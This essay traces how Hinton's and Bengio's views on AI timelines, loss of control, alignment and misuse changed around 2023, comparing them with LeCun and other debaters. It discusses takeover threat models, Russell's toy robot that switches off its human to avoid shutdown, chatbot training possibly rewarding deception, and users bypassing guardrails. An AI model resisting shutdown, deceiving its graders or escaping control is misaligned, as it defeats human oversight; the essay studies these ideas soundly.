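These reasons aren't equally strong. The point about sharing is hard to dispute, because computers can copy files exactly. The estimate of knowledge per connection is shakier, because it counts the sort of facts a model picks up by reading far more than any person could, and leaves out most of what a brain does with its connections, such as seeing and walking. LeCun told Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, whereas self-driving cars had needed hundreds of thousands of hours of training.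 A machine could be better than people at storing facts and still be worse at learning from a few examples.

Hinton's failed project is the weakest evidence of the three. Nobody knows how the brain learns, so his guesses would probably have failed even if the brain's real method were better than backpropagation. The failure is therefore about as likely either way, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. But a reconstruction of his beliefs depends only on how convincing he found the evidence, and he seems to have found it very convincing.

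### Sooner, and further beyond us

The argument about digital intelligence changed two of Hinton's beliefs. He had thought that machines would get better by becoming more like brains. On that view, scientists first had to work out how brains learn, which could take many decades, and the resulting machines might not get very far beyond the brain.

If digital networks already learn better than brains, companies can build larger networks without waiting for advances in neuroscience. TIME noted that AI systems might have as many connections as the brain in less than five years at the rate they were growing. In the University of Toronto interview, Hinton said this was when he changed his mind about "how long before we get superintelligence". So his timelines changed partly because of this argument, and presumably also because of PaLM and the chatbots.

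The argument also applies to how capable AI becomes after it matches us. Once one network is as good as a person, thousands of copies can study different things and pool the results, so the system soon knows far more than any person. Smithsonian Magazine printed more of Hinton's remark that he had suddenly switched his views on whether AI would be more intelligent than people. He added that these systems were already very close to that and would be "much more intelligent than us in the future". Hinton therefore seems to have changed his mind about both when AI will overtake us and how far ahead it will get, so recording only a timelines update would be a mistake.

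We shouldn't take his "whether" too literally. In 2015 he had compared AI to parents and humanity to their child, so he already accepted that AI might one day be smarter than us. He told The New York Times that he had thought this was "way off", which also implies that he expected it eventually. Perhaps by "these things" he meant the digital networks that companies were already building. If so, he had first expected that some kind of machine not yet invented would one day be smarter than us, and he came to expect that a kind that already exists would become much smarter. That is a smaller change than readers would infer from the quote alone, which is how Hamilton and others reprint it.

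A larger gap in intelligence also makes it harder for us to stay in control. When Hinton gave Lazarus the example of the mother and baby in 2023, he added that they are fairly close in intelligence, while AI will be much more intelligent than we are. In the earlier formula, a larger gap raises *m*, the chance of loss of control, just as losing eight years of safety work did for Ana. Hinton could therefore have become more afraid of losing control without changing his mind about how hard it is to align an AI of a given ability.

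### Was he already pessimistic about control?

The best reason to think that Hinton didn't change his mind about control is his example of a mother and baby. In 2015 he said that the more intelligent party is generally in charge, and gave the mother and baby as the exception. In 2023 he asked Lazarus for cases where a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. When Lazarus couldn't think of any, Hinton gave the same exception and the same explanation, that nature has wired the mother to respond. We rarely find someone's answers so similar eight years apart.

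If he had changed his mind about control, we would also expect him to mention something he had learned about it, such as an experiment in which a model resisted its makers. Several people asked him what had changed. He told Lazarus about the joke and the thought that digital intelligence might be "a much better form of intelligence". He gave PBS three "ingredients": the joke, the knowledge packed into so few connections, and the sharing between copies. According to University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, that October he cited the rapid progress of language models and the advantages of copying. These reasons are all about what AI can do rather than whether it will do what we want.

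This silence is more informative than most because he was being asked for his reasons. His three answers aren't independent evidence, since by October he had been saying much the same thing for months, and people don't always know what changed their minds. But it would be odd for him to become much more pessimistic about alignment and leave it out every time.

Some of what he said in 2023 sounds more hopeful than his talk of a hopeless camp. He told PBS that developers should run lots of little experiments to find out how to keep control. He guessed that 99% of the money was going into developing AI and 1% into work on its dangers, and said the split should be more like half and half. Someone sure that control was impossible would have little reason to ask for either. In the University of Toronto interview, he said maybe we could keep smarter machines benevolent, "But maybe not."

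At other times he was much gloomier. In September he told Toronto Life that he saw no chance of people keeping control of AI systems "if they want control", and that it would be "hopeless", a word he had also used at the Royal Society. In October he told his university audience his best guess was that AI would take over, but he hoped he was wrong.

The words "if they want control" help to reconcile these remarks. In 2023 Hinton thought that people could not restrain a superintelligent AI that wanted power, and his comparison with parents and children suggests that he also thought so in 2015. Whether people could build an AI that never wants power is a separate question, and much closer to what we mean by alignment difficulty. In November 2023 Rothman quoted him as saying that this was the research question and that "nobody knows the answer".

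We don't know how he would have answered the second question in 2015, because no one had a chance to ask him. His closest remark was about biological hardwiring, and it suggests that the right kind of design can make a smarter creature care about a weaker one. (His later proposal to give AI maternal instincts builds on the same exception.) He might have thought that engineers could achieve something similar within fifty years, or that it was impossible. So we can record his pessimism about restraining a smarter AI as unchanged, but his earlier view of alignment difficulty is unknown.

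### What it means to have "ignored" a threat

One sentence in the Lazarus interview seems to contradict this reading. "I'd always kind of ignored the existential threat before about it wiping out humanity," Hinton said, and he now thought there was a significant chance of it. If he already believed in 2015 that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones, it is unclear how he could have ignored the threat this implied.

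He may have meant that he knew about the risk but gave it no attention, which is what people usually mean when they say they ignored something. In 2015 he could immediately explain why control would be hard, but only after a reporter had asked him. When Bostrom gave him an opening to say what was bad about AI, he talked about governments.

He also had a habit of setting dangers aside. According to The New York Times, when people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb, and say that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. His answer to Bostrom in 2015 was similar, which supports his memory here too. He had just predicted that governments would use his field's inventions to terrorize people, and he carried on because discovery was sweet. Since he could set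 aside a danger he expected, the fact that he ignored another one doesn't show that he thought it improbable.

But the sentence may also mean that he had thought the probability was low. "Now I think there's a significant chance of that" implies that he hadn't thought so before. He also told Lazarus that until very recently the risks had looked "a long way off and not certain". "Not certain" is about probability, although it fits a 90% risk as well as a 1% risk.

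"A long way off" suggests a third possibility, that his old timelines made the probability low for any period he cared about. The numbers in this example are invented because Hinton's own stated probabilities are too unsteady to use. Suppose that in 2015 he gave superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 60% chance of escaping human control if it did, for a 3% chance of losing control by 2050. If by 2023 he had raised the chance of arrival to 90% and left the chance of escape at 60%, the chance of losing control would be 54%. He might easily have ignored a 3% risk in his sixties and been unable to ignore a 54% risk in 2023, even if he had learned nothing new about control.

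This explanation fits the rest of the record best, but it doesn't explain why Hinton put no time limit on the threat when he talked to Lazarus. His 2015 argument already implied a high chance that AI would take over eventually, whether in 2070 or 2170. He had probably never drawn that conclusion, because few people work out the odds of disasters that might happen after their death. If so, in 2023 he paid more attention to the threat and thought it more likely to happen within decades, but we can't tell whether he also thought it more likely to happen at all.

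(Attention and belief can also come apart in the other direction. Hinton told TIME that his emotions hadn't yet caught up with what he now believed, because it is very hard to get your head around the idea that something will replace us as the "apex intelligence".)

### An old worry about misuse

Hinton had worried about what powerful people would do with AI since long before 2015. In the 1980s he left a post at Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then funded most American AI research. Leaving a job is stronger evidence of that worry than a remark at a party. Lazarus also wrote that Hinton's earlier qualms had been only about how people would apply AI. The 2015 conversation is mostly consistent with that, since he brought up misuse himself but discussed control only when asked.

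So his remark in 2023 that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors doesn't show that he had just become worried about them. Some of his examples were newer than his conversation with Bostrom, though. He told PBS that organizations like Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had affected the Brexit vote by pumping out fake news, and that people had manipulated Facebook to influence the 2016 American election. Both votes took place after that conversation. His concern about fakes may well have grown between 2016 and 2022, after the first date we are comparing and before the second.

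It is less clear whether he thought misuse had become easier. In 2015 he predicted that political systems would use AI to terrorize people, which is a claim about what governments want and will do. In 2023 he talked about how hard it is to stop people from misusing AI, including people with far fewer resources than a government. He could have held both views in both years. Or he could have thought in 2015 that only states could do serious harm with AI, and changed his mind when anyone with a laptop could produce convincing fakes.

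He also thought some kinds of misuse could be stopped. He told PBS that governments could treat fake videos like counterfeit money and send people to prison for ten years if they made a video with AI and didn't label it. He had discussed the idea with Senator Bernie Sanders, who liked it. The trouble, he said, was that some politicians would like to lose democracy. He had expressed much the same worry about politicians to Bostrom.

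### The table for Hinton

The table uses our coding scheme's evidence grades, from 1 (strongest) to 4 (weakest). Restraining an AI that wants power and building one that doesn't have separate rows because the evidence about them differs so much. The last row is about salience, not a belief.

| Belief | Before | After (2023) | Grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | No sooner than 2070 (2015); remembered in 2023 as 20 to 50 years, or 30 to 50 or longer | 5 to 20 years, with great uncertainty | 1 | Much shorter, though we can't say how much of the change came in 2023 |
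| How far AI will exceed people | Brains are better than the machines (remembered); AI may be smarter than us some day (2015) | Digital intelligence may already be better, and will be much more intelligent than us | 2 | Probably further |
| Restraining an AI that wants power | Less intelligent things have no good track record of control (2015) | The same argument, with the same exception | 3 | Unchanged |
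| Alignment difficulty | Only a hint about "biological hardwiring" (2015) | Nobody knows how to stop AI from wanting control | None | Unknown |
| Ease of misuse | Political systems will use AI to terrorize people (2015) | It is hard to see how to stop bad actors | 3 | The worry is old; whether he thought misuse had become easier is unknown |
| Attention to the existential threat | "Kind of ignored" it (remembered) | The main thing he talks about | 2 | Much greater |

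## What changed in Yoshua Bengio's assessment?

Bengio explained his change of mind step by step in the August 2023 essay, whereas Hinton explained his piecemeal in interviews. ChatGPT and GPT-4 first convinced Bengio that human-level AI would come much sooner than he had thought. He then noticed how easily people could use such systems to cause harm. Finally, he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to control an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by acting on its own.

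Such an orderly account is worth checking against the many interviews Bengio gave before 2023. Several interviewers asked him about exactly these topics.

### From "no clue" to 5 to 20 years

Bengio recalled that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He found cases where it was incoherent, which suggested that it was still far from what psychologists call System 2, the slow, deliberate reasoning we use for long division. But within a month or two he was more and more impressed. It could usually pass for a person in a text conversation, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4 then made clear progress on System 2, although he thought it probably had much the same design as ChatGPT, with more computing power and longer training or better data.

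Bengio had argued in his own papers that deep learning lacked some ingredients for System 2, but human-level AI now looked close whether or not it needed them. If scale alone was closing the gap, the ingredients might be unnecessary. If they were necessary, he thought he might be close to finding them, because he had spent over two years on a new way to train large networks to reason.

In 2023, Bengio changed his mind mainly about how far along the field was. He hadn't concluded that scale was enough. In March, he and Hu granted in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that scaling "seems to work really well" but maintained that large models don't think like humans. He had said in 2018 that the way to human-level AI was to build System 2 out of deep learning, and in July 2023 he told the Senate that his own work led him to believe a breakthrough on reasoning could be near.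 This evidence is unusual because few people outside his laboratory could judge it and scientists tend to be hopeful about their current project.

Bengio's statements from before 2023 are vaguer than he later remembered. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) asked him for his best guess at a date. He refused, saying it was useless to guess because "we have no clue", and added only that it wouldn't happen in the next few years. He gave a similar answer in June 2019 in Takahashi's *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*: "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years."

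Ten years from 2019 is 2029, which falls within the range of 2028 to 2043 that Bengio gave in 2023. His old and new dates overlap, unlike Hinton's, so in 2019 he hadn't ruled out an early arrival, though he thought it unlikely. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook discussion from later that year in which he wrote that AI clever enough to foil our attempts to give it harmless objectives could come, but "probably not in the near future".

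By 2023, Bengio remembered a more definite forecast than he had published. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June, gives his old estimate as 20 to 100 years. In July he told the Senate it had been between a few decades and a century, and in August he made it "decades to centuries". He may have had a private estimate all along that he didn't want to publish, or he may have later turned a noncommittal view into a forecast. His new estimate stayed almost the same in all three texts. By the FAQ's figures, the near end of his range fell from 20 years to 5 and the far end from 100 to 20, so he expected the wait to be four or five times shorter.

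We shouldn't take his stated confidence too literally, because his range of 5 to 20 years is probably a rough guess. In the FAQ he gave it as a 95% confidence interval for superhuman intelligence, and in August he gave it with 90% confidence for human-level AI. The FAQ's interval leaves at most a 5% chance that superhuman AI takes more than 20 years. Yet he also wrote there that it "could still be decades in the future" and that he hoped so, which is odd if he considered that so improbable.

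Bengio also came to expect AI to pass human level almost automatically, without any further discovery. In 2019 he had accepted only that it might surpass us some day. He credited the change to Hinton's argument that digital systems can share what they learn. He took that argument from a talk Hinton gave in May 2023, so their agreement on it isn't independent evidence.

### A sceptic with Bengio's old opinions

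The FAQ is a dialogue in which a sceptic asks the questions and Bengio answers as someone who is worried. Bengio had made several of the sceptic's points himself.

The sceptic compares research to climbing a mountain, only to find another mountain behind it. Bengio had used this comparison, which he credits to LeCun, with both Ford and Takahashi. The sceptic also complains that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, and Bengio had told Ford much the same. Later the sceptic proposes ignoring extinction because it is so uncertain. Bengio had taken a milder position only about two months earlier, soon after he signed the pause letter, when he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that risks become more uncertain the further off they are, while harm to people alive today is much more tangible.

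In the FAQ, Bengio admits only once that he used to share the sceptic's opinion. When the sceptic asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, Bengio answers, "I used to think exactly like this". He explains that he had believed superhuman intelligence was still far in the future until ChatGPT and GPT-4 made him expect it sooner.

His reply about the mountains is more surprising, because he agrees with the sceptic. He writes that there may or may not be a major obstacle that nobody can see yet, which is almost what he said in 2019. But in 2018 he was unsure about the future and unconcerned, whereas in 2023 he thought that this uncertainty called for "agnostic prudence".

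So Bengio changed his mind partly about what to do when nobody knows the answer. Two people can be equally unsure whether something is dangerous and still disagree about whether to go ahead with it. This change in caution doesn't belong to any of our three beliefs, although shorter timelines probably helped to cause it, because it is easier to be relaxed about a possible danger if you expect it to be decades away.

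### An old worry about misuse and a new one

In 2016, when asked whether it was important to think about the consequences of AI, Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that he wasn't worried about computers taking over the world in the foreseeable future. He was "more worried about misuse of AI", such as bad military uses and manipulative advertising. He told Ford that he was campaigning against killer robots, and that a government could use existing technology to build a Big Brother society within a few years. According to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019), he said that those in power could use AI to keep and increase their power. That same week he joined more than two dozen researchers in asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition software to the police.

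It is therefore strange that he wrote in the August essay that he had looked the other way on misuse. He must have meant misuse on a catastrophic scale, because a sentence earlier he recalls wanting to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

Most of Bengio's earlier examples of AI misuse involved people who were already powerful, such as generals, police forces, large advertisers and authoritarian governments. In 2023 he started to worry about people with very little power. He realized that language models had learned a great deal about society that bad actors could exploit. Anyone could redirect a harmless model with the right prompt, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Either method costs almost nothing and takes less skill than building a harmful system from scratch. The program AutoGPT also showed him that people could cheaply make a chatbot act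 on the internet in pursuit of a goal.

Bengio gave the senators a more alarming example from a June 2023 study, in which non-experts got GPT-4 to advise them on how to design pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The study came too late to have started his worry but may have strengthened it.

The number of people with access matters a great deal in his reasoning. In the FAQ he asked experts to estimate four probabilities and combine them:

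risk = P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

P_A is the chance that within ten years we know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford. P_B and P_C both assume that we do. P_B is the chance that someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and P_C is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the chance that our existing defences save us anyway. This is our earlier formula with an extra term for defence, which may well be the input that was missing from his 20% figure. In June he clearly thought of misuse and loss of control as separate dangers, but he didn't publish his own values for them.

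Bengio remarked that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. This is because P_B and P_C are both about what "someone on Earth" will do. If a million people can use the AI, and each has a one in ten million chance of giving it a catastrophic instruction, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10%. With a thousand users, it is 0.01%. (The risk falls by less if each user is more dangerous. At one in 100,000 each, a catastrophic instruction is almost certain with a million users, and still has a 1% chance with a thousand.) Chatbots that anyone can instruct in plain English therefore made him more worried about both malicious and careless users.

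One of Bengio's recollections about misuse conflicts with the record. In an interview from the autumn of 2023, published in Lovely's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he traced his worries in order and said he had realized only "more recently" that even if we knew how to build a safe AI, somebody could use the same methods to build an unsafe one. But he had raised this point in the 2019 debate, when he asked how we could guarantee that no single human would "unleash dangerous AIs in the world", even if there were ways to prevent misaligned AI. He had either forgotten making the point or only begun to take it seriously in 2023. This shows how easily people can mistake an old belief that has become more salient for a new one, even when the belief is their own.

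The technical point about prompts and fine-tuning does seem to have changed how probable Bengio thought misuse was. He named specific facts about existing systems that he hadn't known or hadn't appreciated, and they bear directly on how easy misuse is. But we don't have an earlier record of how easy he thought misuse would be for an amateur.

### What he already knew about control

Bengio had looked at the problem of controlling AI before 2023, probably seriously, but his account of control reads most like a discovery. He wrote that he started reading more about AI safety in 2023 and came to a "critically important conclusion", that we don't yet know how to make an AI agent controllable.

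About ten years earlier he had supervised a master's student, David Krueger, who was very concerned about AI safety. Bengio told Lovely that he didn't pay much attention at the time. In January 2017 he went to a conference on beneficial AI, where discussions of safety "left a strong impression" on him, as he told Conn (2017) in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*. That July, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $2.4 million to his institute for technical research on the risks of advanced AI, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues at the University of Montreal.

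He already had doubts about alignment then. One principle he signed at the conference was that people should design highly autonomous AI so that its goals "can be assured" to align with human values. He thought "assured" was perhaps too strong. He explained that many human values are innate and a machine might not be able to learn them from data, so it wasn't clear that perfect alignment was possible. He would have preferred wording like "we'll do our best".

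A year or so later he sounded much less concerned. When Ford asked about warnings of an existential threat from superintelligent AI, Bengio called it "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". His reason was that such scenarios weren't compatible with how people built AI at the time, and he added that things might be different in a few decades. He was saying that the problem was remote, and he didn't say how hard control would be if the problem arose.

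In 2019 Bengio publicly recommended Russell's *Human Compatible*. In his endorsement, printed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores*, he called machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend" a fundamental challenge for humanity. Endorsements are usually generous, but in the debate that year he showed that he had followed Russell's argument.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered with a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best strategy is to press the button, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for power. LeCun and Zador replied that people would have to be very stupid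 to build a powerful machine without safeguards.

Bengio summarized both sides, then wrote that in his view everything depended on whether we could handle misaligned values. He said it wasn't clear that we could, but it seemed reasonable to think we would be able to in the future.

Someone could believe that in 2019 and, without changing their mind, also believe in 2023 that nobody had found a solution yet. To show that Bengio came to think alignment was harder, we would need evidence that he had stopped expecting a solution or expected it to take more years of work. The FAQ has some signs of this. He wrote that over a decade of research had produced little that was reassuring. He also pointed out that the usual way of fine-tuning chatbots rewards them for pleasing the people who grade their answers, which may teach them to deceive. That is a reason to think alignment is harder, but he didn't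 say it had changed his own estimate.

He was also "quite confident" that, if people gave up on agents, we could build useful and safe oracles, systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. Elsewhere in the FAQ he says that nobody yet knows how to build such tools reliably, so he must have been confident about what we could achieve eventually. But he worried that someone could easily wrap a program around an oracle to turn it into an agent, as AutoGPT had done with ChatGPT. His technical pessimism was therefore mostly about agents, and partly about what people would do with a safe design.

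He may also have raised his standard of safety, which would make the same research more alarming to him. In the 2019 debate he suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing alignment, while Russell wasn't willing to risk humanity's existence even at those odds. Bengio didn't say which side he was on. In the August 2023 essay he looked for a way to "guarantee the safety of humanity", which is closer to Russell's standard.

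The clearest change is in how much attention Bengio gave to existential risk. After reading Russell's book, he still believed that AI research was on a good path and thought existential risk would matter only in a distant future. Taking the risk seriously also meant asking whether his life's work was dangerous, which gave him a reason not to dwell on it. He told Lovely that, like many people, he "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". By August 2023 he was thinking about what might happen to his 20-month-old grandchild. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* reported that he intended to start shifting his work towards technical safety research, which takes much more commitment than giving an interview.

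### Did shorter timelines set off the rest?

Bengio may have become worried about misuse and control because he came to expect human-level AI sooner. Or he may have had separate evidence for each of the three changes, and would have become worried about misuse and control even if he had still thought human-level AI was a century away.

Bengio's comments to Lovely support the idea that timelines came first. Russell's book had begun to show him that the problem was "not so easy", and then "when my timeline changed, like, one plus one equals two". He already believed that nobody knew how to make AI safe, and now he also believed that it might arrive in five years. He added that if we were lucky it would take longer, which would give us more time to find solutions.

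As we saw with Bengio's 20% figure, shorter timelines alone could have made him several times as worried about the near future, even if he had learned nothing new about alignment.

Shorter timelines also made the problem easier for Bengio to think about. In the August essay he explained that he used to imagine human-level AI as quite different from current systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. If it was only a few years away, it would probably resemble GPT-4, and he could work on its dangers straight away. This may be why he began to read about safety again.

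The case that Bengio's concern rested on evidence separate from his timelines is strongest for misuse. People can already prompt a chatbot to write propaganda, regardless of when human-level AI arrives. Bengio told the senators that people could already use existing systems to cause deliberate harm. ChatGPT's command of language showed him that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and it also meant that a machine could impersonate a voter or a friend. So ChatGPT probably changed his beliefs about both timelines and misuse, without either change causing the other.

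He also had some separate evidence about control. In his statement on the pause letter, he wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. By June he was using AutoGPT to show how easily people could give such a system goals. The two claims are compatible because the first was about a model becoming an agent by itself and the second was about users turning it into one. But he had learned that the step from chatbot to agent was small, which made loss of control look more likely even to someone with long timelines.

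That statement is also the best check on the order of events, because he wrote it in the spring, while his views were still changing. He said that his opinion had changed because of an "unexpected acceleration", and that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. He said that what people could do with these tools, through bad intentions or ignorance of the consequences, was very dangerous and likely. He listed systems that do harm against their programmers' wishes as a longer-term risk, and still described himself as fundamentally optimistic. But in July he warned the Senate that loss of control could become possible in as little as a few years.

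This agrees with the order in the August essay, where timelines come first, then misuse, then control. It fits less well with the Lovely interview, where misuse comes last, although Bengio was talking there about people who would deliberately build an unsafe superhuman AI, not about propaganda. He wrote the spring statement to explain to the public a letter that many had called alarmist, so he may have played down his fear of losing control. But he wrote it closest to the events and gained nothing by naming acceleration as the cause.

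Shorter timelines therefore seem to have triggered most of his new concern about control, by giving urgency to an argument he already understood. The same chatbots also prompted his concern about amateurs misusing AI, but that concern was based on separate evidence, and he would probably have kept it even if progress had stalled at GPT-4.

### Bengio's beliefs one by one

The grades are the same as for Hinton, from 1 (strongest) to 4 (weakest). The last two rows are about caution and salience.

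| Belief | Before | After (2023) | Grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Ten years or 100, nobody knows, but probably not soon (2019); remembered as 20 to 100 years, or decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years | 1 for the direction, 2 for the size | A changed probability: much shorter |
| How far AI will exceed people | AI might surpass us some day (2019) | Human-level AI will automatically become superhuman | 3 | Probably further, on Hinton's argument |
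| Alignment difficulty | Not clear that we can solve it, but reasonable to think we will (2019) | Nobody knows how to make an agent controllable, and research so far is not reassuring | 3 | Perhaps harder, but much of the change is a shorter deadline |
| Ease of misuse | Armies, governments and companies will abuse AI (2016 to 2019) | Almost anyone can cheaply turn a capable system to harm | 2 | A changed probability for amateurs; the worry about powerful people is old |
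| Caution when nobody knows | Not concerned about existential threats (2018) | "Agnostic prudence" | 3 | Probably more cautious |
| Attention to loss of control | "Science fiction" (2018); understood the argument but set it aside (2019) | Plans to move his research towards safety | 1 | Much greater |

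## Why did similar changes in timelines leave experts with different levels of concern?

In his Senate testimony of July 2023, Bengio said that he, Hinton and LeCun, the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, had all revised their timelines and now expected human-level AI "within a few years to a couple of decades". Hinton and Bengio were alarmed, but LeCun had told reporters in Paris in June that it was "preposterously ridiculous" to think AI posed a grave threat to humanity (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023).

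If Bengio was right about LeCun, shorter timelines alone aren't enough to alarm someone. We reach this conclusion by comparing two people who changed the same belief and asking what else differs between them. So far, we have mostly compared one person's statements at two dates.

Our formula multiplies the chance of arrival by the chance of catastrophe after arrival, so the same change in timelines adds more risk for someone who puts the second chance higher. Ana put it at 28%, so when she raised the chance of arrival by 2040 from 20% to 60%, her total went from 5.6% to 16.8%. If her colleague Carla makes the same change but puts the chance of catastrophe after arrival at only 1%, Carla's total goes from 0.2% to 0.6%. Both estimates triple, but Ana's rises by 11 percentage points and Carla's by less than half a point.

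### Did LeCun's timelines get shorter?

Bengio was speaking for LeCun, so we should check what LeCun said himself. As a baseline, he told The Wall Street Journal in April 2017 that researchers were still decades away from machines as intelligent as people (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

LeCun's statements from 2023 are vague about timing. In Paris he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but not for many years. On 22 June, before speaking in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat, he told Griffiths that AI systems weren't going to take over the world and become more and more intelligent, "at least not anytime soon". In September he told the Senate that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence" (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony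 of Yann LeCun*). In a December post that DailyAI reprinted, he explained that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years".

Someone who expected human-level AI in 15 years could have said all of this, and so could someone who expected it in 50 years and had thought the same in 2017. The December post fits the far end of the range Bengio gave the senators much better than the near end.

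Bengio told Griffiths that LeCun was among the experts who thought AI smarter than us "could come in just a few years". Bengio and LeCun are old friends, so Bengio may have known more from private conversations. Max Tegmark, Bengio's partner in the debate, was more careful and thought LeCun had shortened his timelines "a bit, but he should speak for himself". Bengio and Tegmark were about to argue against LeCun, so they had a reason to stress what he conceded.

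Friends can also report each other's estimates imprecisely. LeCun told Griffiths that Hinton used to think human-level AI might be 50 or 100 years away, but Hinton recalled that May that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or longer.

If LeCun did update, he may have done so before 2023. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that people in the field, including him, had been surprised by how well language models worked. (His Senate testimony contains the same sentence, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.) But he told Griffiths that researchers had been surprised two or three years earlier, and much less than the public.

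LeCun's timelines perhaps became somewhat shorter, but the only direct evidence is second-hand, so he is a weaker test case than the Senate testimony suggests. His more recent views don't help us date a change. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when someone asked him at a summit in India in 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he said, "Possibly not in mine," presumably meaning his lifetime.

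Bengio told Griffiths that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparing for it would take so long. He said we need to start working on it "whether it's three years or 30 years". This suggests he would still have been worried if he had shared LeCun's timelines. But in 2018, when he did think such AI was far off, he called the existential threat science fiction. Either his other beliefs or his caution had changed since then, or he was underestimating how much the shorter timelines had affected him.

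### Why LeCun wasn't worried

Most of the reasons LeCun gave that summer were about control. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) where they could be switched off, and make them smarter gradually. He therefore didn't expect anyone to create superintelligence by accident. In Kahn (2023), *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, he said people are "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to untested systems.

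LeCun also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He told TIME that humans want to dominate because evolution made us a social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans are clever and have no such desire. He and Tony Zador had made the same argument in 2019, so we can be fairly confident that his view on this point hadn't changed. Russell had replied to that argument with his example of the coffee robot. LeCun's answer was to build in objectives that the system can't violate while it carries out a task. He compared writing these objectives to writing laws for people. He admitted to Griffiths that he and his colleagues hadn't built his solution yet, "so we don't know if it works."

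In his favourite comparison, asking in 2023 how to make superhuman AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented either. TIME's editors added a note pointing out that thousands of passengers died while engineers worked out how to make flying safe. For anyone who fears extinction, the comparison is weak because engineers could learn from each crash, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

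LeCun expected that people would not build dangerous AI if a safe design turned out to be impossible. He told Griffiths that people in the 1950s had serious plans for nuclear-powered cars and rockets but dropped them because they were too dangerous. Hinton and Bengio were much less sure that companies and governments would behave so sensibly.

LeCun accepted that bad actors would use AI, but thought good people outnumbered them, had more funding and would have more powerful AI. He told TIME that open-source models had been available for years without massive misuse, and he compared the worst predictions, such as lethal pathogens, to the plots of James Bond villains.

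Surprisingly, LeCun agreed with the worriers about chatbots. He called today's language models "intrinsically unsafe", and thought there might be no way to give them guardrails that users couldn't get around. He wasn't alarmed because he didn't think they would lead to human-level AI. He told TIME they were an "off-ramp" from the highway, and he bet Griffiths that something more controllable would replace them within five years. (The bet runs until June 2028.)

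How much shorter timelines worry someone depends partly on why they got shorter. If LeCun had come to expect human-level AI by 2035 because his own research was going well, he could have stayed calm, since he thought his design would be safe. But if he had expected bigger chatbots to reach that level by then, his own argument would have implied that the result was unsafe, and he could have stayed calm only by trusting that nobody would build it.

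This can't be the whole difference between LeCun and Bengio, though. According to Bengio's testimony, Hinton thought the necessary ingredients for human-level AI were probably already known, while Bengio and LeCun both thought something related to reasoning was missing. Bengio still agreed with Hinton about the danger.

Bengio had once been closer to LeCun on control as well. He told Lovely that if asked five or ten years earlier whether AI smarter than us would be dangerous, he might have answered that people would "just build them so that they will do what we want". LeCun was still saying nearly the same thing in June 2023.

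### Four speakers in Toronto

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was LeCun's partner in the debate. The interviews are useful because Griffiths questioned all four speakers about the same dangers before the debate.

| Speaker | When | Control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio (worried) | Perhaps a few years, perhaps decades | Very hard to make a machine do what we intend | Almost certain that someone will give it catastrophic instructions |
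| Tegmark (worried) | "Very imminent" | Always obvious that we could lose it | Some people would tell it to kill as many as possible |
| LeCun (not worried) | Not soon | An engineering problem | Good people will have stronger AI |
| Mitchell (not worried about extinction) | Not in any near future | AI has no desires of its own | The only plausible route to catastrophe, but society is resilient |

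The two worried speakers expected powerful AI sooner than the other two, and also thought it would be harder to control and easier to misuse. Because the same speakers held all these beliefs, we can't tell from the table which of them produced the worry. A speaker who expected superhuman AI in two years but thought it would be easy to control would have been more informative than any of the four.

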